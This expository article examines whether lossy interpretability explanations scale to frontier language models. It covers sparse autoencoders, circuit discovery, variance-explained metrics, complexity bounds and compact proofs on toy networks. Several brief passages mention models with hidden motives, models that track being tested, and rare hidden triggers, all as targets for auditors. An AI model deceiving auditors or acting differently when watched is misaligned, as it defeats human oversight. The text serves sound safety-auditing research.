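# Lossy explanations and the scaling of automated interpretability to frontier-sized models

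## The question and the terms it uses

Automated interpretability uses AI models or algorithms, instead of people, to find, describe and test the parts of a neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Much of the work is on large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies train these models on text instead of programming them, and nobody fully understands how they arrive at an answer.

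Any explanation of a network that a person could use has to be far smaller than the network itself. It is therefore lossy, meaning that nobody could fully recover the network from it, much as a compressed photograph lacks some of the original detail. Researchers disagree about how much an explanation can leave out and still be useful, and about whether methods that worked on small networks still work on frontier-sized models. These are models about as large as the strongest of their time, such as GPT-4 in 2023 or models with trillions of parameters in 2026.

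### What a language model consists of

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. They are arranged in layers, which process the text in order. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which builds on the results of earlier layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode. Within a layer, a neuron is a small unit that takes a weighted sum of incoming numbers and outputs one number, and an attention head is a larger unit that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

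Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with one trillion parameters, which fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. English takes about 6 bytes a word, counting the space, so 2 terabytes of text would hold about 330 billion words. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute* (2024) pooled 190 studies and put adult silent reading at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At 250 words a minute, reading that much text without stopping would take about 2,500 years. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters on any one token, but reading text the size of those alone would take about 80 years.

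The activations add to this. *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model from the same company with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 93 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers each. One activation per layer comes to about 667,000 numbers per token of text.

A researcher who has the model's files can measure every one of these numbers exactly, change any of them, and rerun the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the strange paradox of the field that researchers have complete knowledge of the lowest level but little ability to get from there to an understanding of the whole. They treat an explanation as a particular kind of compression. Compression alone isn't enough, since zipping a file makes it shorter without helping anyone understand its contents.

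### Splitting, describing and testing

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions.

Early researchers began with neurons, which look like the obvious parts of a network, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than an activation has numbers, provided that each feature is present only rarely. A feature here is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept.

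For example, only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three can sit at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, it measures 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so ignoring negative values shows which feature it is. If two features are present, both with strength 1, each measures only 0.5. This seldom happens when features are rare, and a space of 7,168 dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This method assumes that concepts are directions. The assumption has held up for many concepts, though Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that in some models it does not hold for all of them.

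A circuit is the set of parts, with the connections between them, that together produce one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one by hand in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

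Work like this is slow, and *Automating and Scaling Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, calls it infeasible for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The chapter describes an algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery, that automates the search, though a person still picks the behaviour, the example texts and a score. The algorithm starts from the whole network drawn as a graph and works backwards from the output. At each part, it tries deleting each incoming connection and leaves it deleted if the score falls by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. The method has recovered the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Whoever sets the threshold chooses how lossy the explanation will be.

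The simplest method for the second step is to collect the texts on which a part is most active and look for what they have in common. A person can do this, but using a language model makes it practical to repeat the step for a very large number of parts. The resulting description is a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to test it: check its predictions, use it in a practical task, or run the method on a benchmark. If the hypothesis fails, either the description was wrong or the network was divided in the wrong places.

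### What the explanation is an explanation of

When researchers talk about explaining a network, they may be referring to its weights, its activations on some set of texts, or only its behaviour. The meaning of "lossy" is different in each case.

The weights are the most ambitious target to explain, because they determine what the network does on every possible input. An explanation of them is lossy if nobody could rebuild the network from it. The Mary-and-John circuit is very lossy in this sense, because it covers 26 of 144 heads on one type of sentence, and Wang and colleagues left the neurons out of their experiments. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for concentrating on activations and paying little attention to how the weights produce them.

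Explaining activations is easier to score. The loss is the distance between the real activation and the one rebuilt from the explanation, but the score holds only for the kind of text used to measure it. In one case that Sharkey and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

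An explanation of behaviour is a rule that predicts a network's output from its input, and its loss consists of the inputs on which the rule gets the answer wrong. No one has to look inside the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) points out that two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms therefore receive the same explanation. Such an explanation is little help to someone who suspects a model of behaving well for the wrong reasons.

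### Completeness, faithfulness and tractability

Completeness is the share of a network's behaviour or internal computation that an explanation accounts for. In the standard test, as defined in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), researchers keep the parts of the network that the explanation names, replace everything else with values from a baseline, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a test of this kind to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 attention heads by itself kept about 60% of the full model's margin on the task, and a set of 189 heads did better than the full model.

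That second result is a reason to be careful with the word "share". A circuit can score above 100%, presumably because some of the discarded heads were working against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads of that kind in GPT-2 small, along with backup heads that start copying the name only when the usual ones are disabled. Deleting parts therefore changes what the remaining parts do, and a circuit can perform the task well while omitting parts that the network would fall back on.

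Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. Wang and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, in which a circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and also set a stricter standard, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. An explanation that said it carried digits, as a person might, would predict every answer correctly but misdescribe how the network computed them.

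Tractability is whether people can produce, check and use an explanation with the time, computing power and money available. It is limited for the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into text and the other reconstructs the activation from that text. The autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

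### The fraction of variance explained

For activations, the usual measure of loss is the fraction of variance explained. Write x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation. Then:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The bars stand for length, so each term is a squared distance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and explain that guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

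Take three tokens with activations of only two numbers each. Their average is (3, 4).

| Activation | Squared distance from the average | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 8 | (1, 4) | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 4 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| (5, 8) | 20 | (5, 6) | 4 |
| Total | 32 | | 8 |

The fraction of variance explained is 1 − 8/32, or 0.75. The score falls below 0 when a reconstruction does worse than predicting the average activation, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes. Some packages have instead taken the ratio for each activation and then averaged the ratios, which gives 0.77 in this example.

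A more serious problem is that variance is not spread evenly. If one direction holds 99% of it, a reconstruction that gets this direction exactly right and half of everything else wrong scores 0.995. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they examined, because of a few extremely large values that have little to do with the content of the text. If w is that direction's share, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. High scores from different models are therefore hard to compare without knowing how the researchers dealt with this direction.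 Excluding the first token of each text cut its share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Two other measures avoid the problem by putting the reconstruction back into the model and testing how well the model then predicts text. Loss recovered is how much of the model's predictive ability remains after the swap. The compute-equivalent is the training compute of an ordinary model that predicts text as well as the altered one does.

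### Three questions in one

Whether lossy explanations can scale is really three questions, and evidence on one of them often settles little about the others.

One question is how small an explanation can be. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. The theorem leaves open which inputs, and how many. Attempts at near-complete explanations of small networks provide examples where an explanation's length can be compared with the network's size. Reconstruction measurements on large models show how the error falls as the dictionary of features grows.

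How much loss is tolerable depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding a network can mean being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or succeeding at some other practical goal, and these are very different standards. An auditor who suspects a hidden motive needs a tool to be right about one thing, and can confirm it by other means. Someone who wants assurance that a model will never help with a certain kind of attack needs an explanation that omits nothing that could produce that behaviour, so one that is 90% complete may be of little use. The evidence here comes from tests in which researchers know the right answer in advance, often because they planted it, and from safety audits that used these tools before a model's release.

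The remaining question is whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Relevant evidence includes counts of explainable neurons in models of different sizes and searches in large models for mechanisms first found in small ones. Results could fail to carry over because large models contain mechanisms that small ones lack, or because a method that still works becomes too expensive to run. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the sparse dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself, and that no one yet knows whether the cost of such dictionaries rises or falls relative to the cost of the model as models grow.

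## Theory: how short an explanation of a network can be

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the simplest argument against short explanations, which is based on file sizes, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A model's abilities are stored in terabytes of weights, while a person can work with only about a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights into an explanation that short. If someone did, it would suggest that the model itself could be orders of magnitude smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

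They accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by picking out its core features. But this compression loses the long tail of unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with these cases. Risks often arise in them too, so an explanation of ordinary behaviour would be least reliable for the cases a safety team particularly needs to understand.

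Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule. Their own argument applies to this approach too, because a description of large-scale patterns is far shorter than the model and omits exceptions. They disagree with mechanistic researchers partly about which details an explanation can leave out.

The argument is strongest against complete explanations. Suppose a complete manual for a 10-terabyte model is as long as the model. A long novel is about a megabyte, so the manual would fill ten million novels. If human concepts made it a hundred times shorter, it would still fill 100,000 novels. Nobody would read that, but AI tools could search it, or write a page of it only when someone asks a question.

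Most uses don't need the whole manual. An auditor who wants to know when a model is deceiving its users needs to recognise only the parts that become active in deception. If those make up 0.0001% of the model, their share of the 10-terabyte manual is 10 megabytes. Someone who wants a method that keeps working as the model is trained further might need nearly the whole manual. These percentages are guesses, and the auditor also has to find the right 0.0001%, which could require understanding much of the rest.

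### Exact explanations

Theorists measure how short a description can be with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program can include an interpreter for another language. No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every object, so a researcher who finds a short program usually can't tell whether a shorter one exists.

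Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao proves that an explanation with zero error needs a length of at least K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program for f. If g gives the same output as f on every input, any program for g is also a program for f, so it can't be shorter than K(f). An explanation shorter than K(f) by more than a small constant must therefore be wrong on at least one input.

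An explanation needs to give only one wrong answer to satisfy this theorem, and K(f) may also be far smaller than the weights file. Consider a network that learns Go only by playing against itself. The rules, the training code and the random seed fit in a small file, and rerunning the training exactly would reproduce every weight, so K(f) is small even if the weights fill gigabytes. This short description isn't available for a language model whose training text takes more space than its weights, because the program would have to contain the text. Still, the argument from terabytes assumes that no much shorter program computes the same function, and nobody can verify that.

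Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the difficulty of the task instead of the size of the model. They prove that if the environment is complex and the model performs well, an explanation of the model cannot be both short and completely faithful. They count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate from it, to any precision, the probability the model gives to each output.

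The proof turns an explanation into a recipe for the right answer. Let x be a question, y the answer that the environment supplies, and Q(y|x) the probability the model gives to y. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate Q, and a standard coding method then writes y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this code together produce y from x, so they can't be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does so. Leaving out small terms:

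−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Suppose producing an answer from its question takes at least 10,000 bits, and the model gives that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. An explanation of the model then needs at least 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. If a worse model gives the answer a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, its explanation needs at least 1,000 bits.

This requirement is easy to meet for a single answer. A program can simply contain the answer, so C(y|x) is never much more than the answer's length. The requirement is much harder to meet when one explanation must cover many answers, since the shortest program must then produce all of them. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that real language tasks have high complexity, citing the failure of simpler programs to write good text, but say that nobody could calculate that complexity in practice. The result also applies to a network's internal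 states if they are counted as part of its output. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

### Counting everything an explanation needs

Some explanations look short because part of the work happens elsewhere. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, deals with explanations that must stand alone. Such an explanation takes inputs, produces outputs, and lets someone check it without access to the original model. Besides its rules, it may need:

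- adapters, which translate inputs into the terms of the explanation and translate its results back;
- selectors, which decide which rule applies to which input;
- corrections for the cases that the rules get wrong;
- a certificate, which a checker uses to confirm that the explanation is right.

The theorem covers a finite record of the model's inputs and outputs. If an explanation is exact on that record, running its components in order reproduces the record, so the whole explanation can be compiled into a program that simulates the model on those inputs. Apart from fixed overheads, the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

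The statement "the model refuses when feature 4,217 is active" is only one sentence long because it relies on the model to calculate whether the feature is active. To apply the statement without the model, a reader would need a program for that calculation, which depends on every earlier layer of the network.

In experiments on a variety of models, the visible explanation was much shorter than the full description, which also includes any selector, adapter or set of disagreements the explanation needs. The paper recommends that researchers report the length of every part. Local and approximate explanations still save space when every part is counted, provided that these additions are themselves simple.

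Listing a rule's exceptions can take far more space than stating the rule. Suppose a model answers yes or no in a billion cases, and a one-line rule predicts its answer in 99.9% of them, leaving a million exceptions. Identifying one case in a billion takes about 30 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 18.5 bits per exception. If the exceptions have no pattern, listing them takes about 11.4 million bits, or 1.4 megabytes. The rule might take 100 bytes, so an exact explanation, made up of the rule and its exceptions, is about 14,000 times longer than the rule alone. It is still almost ninety times shorter than a table of all billion answers, which takes 125 megabytes.

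If all the exceptions involve dates before 1900, one more line can replace the list. An easier option than explaining the exceptions is to add a line that flags, say, five million cases that include all of them. The two lines are then exact on the other 995 million cases and give no prediction for the flagged ones, and an auditor can run the model on those. This works only if a simple test catches all the exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the long tail is that regular.

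### What a tolerance for error saves

For approximate explanations, Rao defines κ(δ) as the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most δ, so κ(δ) never increases as δ rises. Rao also relates it to the rate-distortion function from information theory, which gives the fewest bits that can describe something to within a given error. Apart from a constant, κ(δ) is at least as large as that function.

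How fast it falls depends on the model. The table below compares two models over the billion yes-or-no cases. One gives answers with no pattern, and the other follows the one-line rule with a million patternless exceptions. The figures come from the standard rate-distortion formula for yes-or-no data.

| Share of wrong answers allowed | Answers with no pattern | Rule with a million exceptions |
|---|---|---|
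| 0 | 125 MB | 1.4 MB |
| 0.05% | 124 MB | 0.65 MB |
| 0.1% | 124 MB | one line |
| 1% | 115 MB | one line |
| 25% | 24 MB | one line |

Allowing 1% error shortens the explanation by only 8% in one case and by practically its whole length in the other. The theorems don't show which case a language model resembles. Finding out requires measurements, such as the loss recovered on large models.

Rao covers the patternless case with a theorem about random yes-or-no functions. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the full table's length, close to the 24 megabytes in the last row, and any explanation that short must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. As stated, the theorem covers any explanation even slightly shorter than the table. That is too strong, because storing the first 60% of the table and guessing "no" for the rest gives the right answer about 80% of the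 time.

Another of Rao's results concerns smooth functions, whose output can change at most L times as fast as their input. One can approximate such a function by dividing the space of inputs into a grid of small boxes and storing one output value for each. To keep the error below δ, the number of boxes has to grow roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where d is the number of input dimensions. Halving δ quadruples the number of boxes in two dimensions and multiplies it by about 10³⁰ in 100 dimensions.

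The grid shows only that an explanation of this size is enough, so it does not establish Rao's conclusion that high-dimensional models are particularly hard to explain. A model that always gives the same answer, whatever its input, also counts as smooth, and it can be explained in one line. Rao also gives a lower bound on the error, meant to confirm the exponential growth, but it implies only that the explanation's length must grow roughly in proportion to d. Some smooth functions do need the full grid, because each box can hold a small bump that can't be predicted from the other boxes. Whether trained networks are like this is an empirical question.

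Real data may also occupy a small part of the input space. Rao shows that the exponent is then the dimension of the data, not of the space. If 1,000-dimensional data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, a grid ten boxes wide needs about 10¹⁰ boxes instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is the paper's most encouraging result for interpretability researchers, but it yields no number for language models because there is no agreed way to assign a dimension to their inputs, which are strings of tokens.

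Explaining a model's behaviour near a single input is easier still. If the output barely changes in that neighbourhood, one stored value is enough. Rao claims that even for larger neighbourhoods the explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of the radius, but the proof doesn't count the space needed to store a value for each part of the neighbourhood.

Rao argues that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. But Rao proves only that there must be some error, which could still be negligible. The lower bound on the error is the smallest gap between two different outputs, whether the explanation is a thousand bits too short or a trillion.

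### Why short is not enough

These theorems can show that an explanation is too short to be exact, but not that a short explanation is useful. A ZIP file of a network's weights explains nothing, yet it probably compresses them better than any interpretability technique does. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits this point to the interpretability researcher Jake Mendel and proposes that a reader should be able to answer a question about one part of the network by consulting a small part of the explanation. ZIP files fail this condition because, to extract one item, a program normally has to unpack much of what comes before it.

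The post warns that an explanation may have to be much longer if a reader is to recover each item by looking up only a few symbols. In the codes it describes, if a reader may look up only two symbols per item, the code's length must grow exponentially with the length of the message. But those codes must also survive damage, which an explanation doesn't need to do. An ordinary uncompressed file, which doesn't have to survive damage either, lets a reader look up any item directly without being exponentially long.

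One commenter on the post suspected that ZIP saves space simply because weights tend to follow a bell curve, and the usual number format wastes bits on such numbers. Zipping a file of random numbers drawn from the same bell curve would test this. Another argued that ZIP compresses the wrong thing, because it looks for patterns in the digits and ignores what the weights do. For example, the digits of a two-by-two matrix with entries 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588 look arbitrary, but the matrix rotates a plane by 54 degrees. A reader who knows that can predict what it does to any point.

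The self-play network is an even harder case than the ZIP file. Its training script is a tiny, exact description of the network, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about how the network chooses a move. To learn that, the reader would have to run the training and study the trained network.

This suggests a different reply to the argument from file sizes, that the weights are the wrong baseline. Weights resemble a program's source code, compact and exact but hard to follow. The brute-force way to learn what a network does is to run it on every text and record each step, and an explanation should shorten that record. For Kimi K3, storing one activation vector per layer for each of a trillion tokens, at 16 bits a number, would take about 1.3 exabytes, roughly 240,000 times the size of its weights at the same precision. By this standard, an explanation could be longer than the weights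 and still save a great deal of work. Researchers have made this idea exact for small networks, where a proof of accuracy that uses the model's mechanism can be much shorter than a check of every input.

A record of this kind is a baseline for an explanation, not a substitute for one. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A full record of one run on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, holds about 97,646 steps. The record is perfectly faithful, but it is too long for anyone to read in full, and the only way to compare two records is to match them exactly. It also leaves out situations the agent never encountered. The same is true of a record covering a trillion tokens of text, so changing the baseline doesn't resolve the worry about rare cases.

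That project first tried to compress its records into a grammar, a set of rules for generating the sequence of actions. The researchers could not prove that the grammar reproduced the original records, so they dropped it as evidence. They kept only simple statistics, such as how often a rule held and the average reward when it did. These lose more detail than a correct grammar would, but anyone can check them by using a program to recalculate them from the records.

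### When short explanations should exist

The principle of minimum description length combines an explanation's size with its errors. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* applies it to networks by treating the network's behaviour as the data:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that recover the behaviour

For the billion cases, the one-line rule takes 100 bytes plus 1.4 megabytes of corrections. A rival explanation with 10 kilobytes of rules that is right in 99.99% of cases would need only about 184 kilobytes of corrections. Its total would be far smaller, although its rules would take a hundred times as long to read.

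The researcher sets a limit on error and then looks for the shortest explanation within it, rather than minimizing the total of length and error. Scientists with noisy data can't separate length from error so cleanly, but an interpretability researcher can, because they know exactly what the network computes. The one-line rule is the best choice if the limit is 0.1%, but it is too inaccurate for a limit of 0.05%, which requires the longer rules.

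The same framework applies to the question of how finely to divide a network. Smaller parts are each simpler to describe, but there are more connections between them, and the new parts may match human concepts less well. Redividing the network is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to the effort of interpretation. A program can calculate the length of a description, but the effort of interpretation depends on the reader, and researchers have no agreed way to express it in bits.

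None of this guarantees that a short explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a conjecture for that, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they perform well on inputs they never saw in training. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

The argument starts from regularities in the world, which also appear in the training data. A network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has learned some of these regularities, and anything regular has a description shorter than a list of its cases. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has nothing to generalise. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence that something in the network is compressible.

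Two gaps remain between that and human understanding. Much of a network's skill might consist of memorised answers or many unreliable rules of thumb, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept is possible for some behaviours. The network might also have found regularities for which people have no concepts. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from human experience that skill often can't be put into words. A driver can seldom say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. If models handle unusual cases in that way, the exceptions to any short rule will look patternless to a human reader even if they follow a pattern.

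*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses a weaker version of the conjecture, limited to most of the important behaviour, and its theorems don't depend on the conjecture. The paper suggests that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, researchers will discover this when no compression succeeds. In practice, they would know only that they had failed to find a compression, and one could still exist.

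### Realistic inputs and access to the model

With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵²⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. If a theorem shows only that an explanation must fail on at least one of them, that prompt may be nonsense that nobody will ever type. Rao tries to extend the result to average error over a realistic set of inputs, but the extension doesn't hold. A model could follow a simple rule on all realistic text and behave erratically on gibberish. That rule would have zero error on realistic text, however complex the model is elsewhere.

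Allowing a small error can make an explanation much shorter. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* studies certificates, which are sets of input values that, once fixed, settle a model's prediction. A certificate with a single value can have an error of 1% even when exact certificates are far longer. For instance, suppose a model answers yes if a master switch and at least 35 of 100 other switches are on. If the other switches are set at random, predicting yes whenever the master switch is on is wrong less than once in a thousand times. An exact certificate for a yes must include the master switch and 35 others.

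Exact explanations are also harder to check. Without some assumption about the model, confirming that a certificate has no errors can mean running the model on every input that fits it, and there may be exponentially many. Estimating a small error rate takes only a modest sample. If 3,000 random cases contain no error, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Sampling works for the inputs a model ordinarily receives, but it would almost certainly miss a hidden behaviour that one prompt in a billion triggers. Attackers search deliberately for such prompts, so the worst case matters even if it is very unlikely in normal use. The sceptics' concern that lossy explanations omit exceptions is strongest here.

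The length theorems also matter less when the person using an explanation has the model too, as an auditor inside a company does. For someone who already has the weights, the shortest exact description of the model's behaviour is an instruction to run it, which takes a few bytes. The explanation therefore doesn't have to produce outputs or stand alone. An auditor given the one-sentence explanation "This feature seems to track suspicion of being tested" can suppress the feature, rerun the model and see what changes.

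Finding a useful statement and testing it still takes computing power and people's time. Kolmogorov complexity leaves this out, because it counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program runs. Suzuki and Wang list this omission among the limitations of their theorem and suggest studying tasks that require a minimum running time.

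## Small networks explained almost completely

When an explanation is a proof, its length can be measured by the computation needed to check it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this measure on small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turned explanations of how a network works into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. They could also run the networks on every possible input, so they knew the true accuracy and could see how much each shortcut in a proof lowered the accuracy that the proof could guarantee.

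### Finding the largest of four numbers

The task is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks are transformers, the type used in most language models, with only one layer, a single attention head and no neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and the networks' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

Researchers worked out how one of the networks does the task, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. For the list 3, 10, 49, 50, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and almost all the rest to 49, so 50 normally gets the highest score.

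Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. When the program skips part of the calculation, it has to use the worst case for that part, so the guarantee from a bad explanation is low but still true.

The most thorough program runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the list. The network predicts from the last position, so the last number matters separately. If the network is right on every simplified list made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. The program then only has to check combinations of three numbers.

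An even shorter program has to check pairs and make worst-case assumptions about everything else. Attention falls off so steeply that the program can treat all the numbers well below the largest as a single case. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants of this proof, bringing the total to 102 strategies. The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks for some of these strategies.

| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
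|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with worst-case assumptions about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with the attention scores reduced to one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper treatment of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

Checking combinations of three instead of every list reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy the proof guarantees by 4.6 percentage points. Checking pairs instead reduces the computation by another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The last two shortcuts save little or no computation in a network this small, partly because the proofs still calculate the copying step in full. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound that step.

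They also counted how many numbers a reader must still fill in after accepting the structure that a proof assumes. The count is about a billion for the proof that checks every list, 16,000 for the proof that checks combinations of three, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter proofs. By this measure, shorter proofs reflected more understanding.

Some omissions weaken a guarantee far more than others. The 70.2% guarantee depends on a small trick, and without it a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. To see how it works, suppose a program needs the lowest possible total of two quantities. One equals y, which lies between 0 and 10, and the other equals −y plus a small amount between −1 and 1. The total can never fall below −1. A program that finds the two minimums separately gets 0 and −11, for a total of −11, because it ignores that both quantities depend on the same y.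 If it first moves the average of the second quantity at each y into the first, which takes almost no extra work, it gets the correct total of −1.

The attention scores form a table in which one pattern, giving more attention to larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Reducing the table to that pattern is a kind of simplification that interpretability researchers often make. In networks where the pattern dominated more, the guarantee came closer to the true accuracy, even though the proofs were equally long. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation between networks in how close the guarantee came. More faithful explanations therefore gave tighter bounds at the same length, though this is a correlation in one toy task.

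### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small errors that have no pattern as a main obstacle to doing this for larger models. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Simplifying the finished table introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save more work, but the worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which makes the guarantee useless.

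A proof must allow for all the errors pushing in the same direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 can add up to 1, although the total is typically about 0.1 if their directions are random. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to include a reason why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists.

Depth makes this worse, because later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. In *BlockCert* (2025), researchers dealt with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by measuring the error of a replacement for each block of the network and combining the errors. Write ε for the error that a block introduces and L for the most that a block can multiply an error passing through it. Then:

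total error ≤ sum over blocks of (ε for that block × the product of L for all later blocks)

If each of 20 blocks could double an error, an error in the first could grow by a factor of about 520,000. If no block amplifies errors, they add up. The researchers could not prove a useful limit on amplification for every block, so they assumed one. They measured the errors on recorded prompts and claim no guarantee for all inputs.

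### Proofs for other tasks

The networks that find the largest number have no neurons. Neurons are harder to summarise than attention heads because their response isn't a straight line, and many output zero until their input passes a threshold. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the neurons of such networks and what comes out, but had confirmed what happens in between only by running the network on every input.

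Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that the neurons together approximate an integral. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer and k one of a handful of frequencies that the network uses. The integral over φ from −π to π is:

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The approximation error depends on how wide and how evenly spaced the rectangles are, and a program can read both from the weights without running the inputs one by one. The program's running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and it guarantees an error smaller than the quantity the neurons compute. Yip and colleagues found that the account also holds for another 150 networks.

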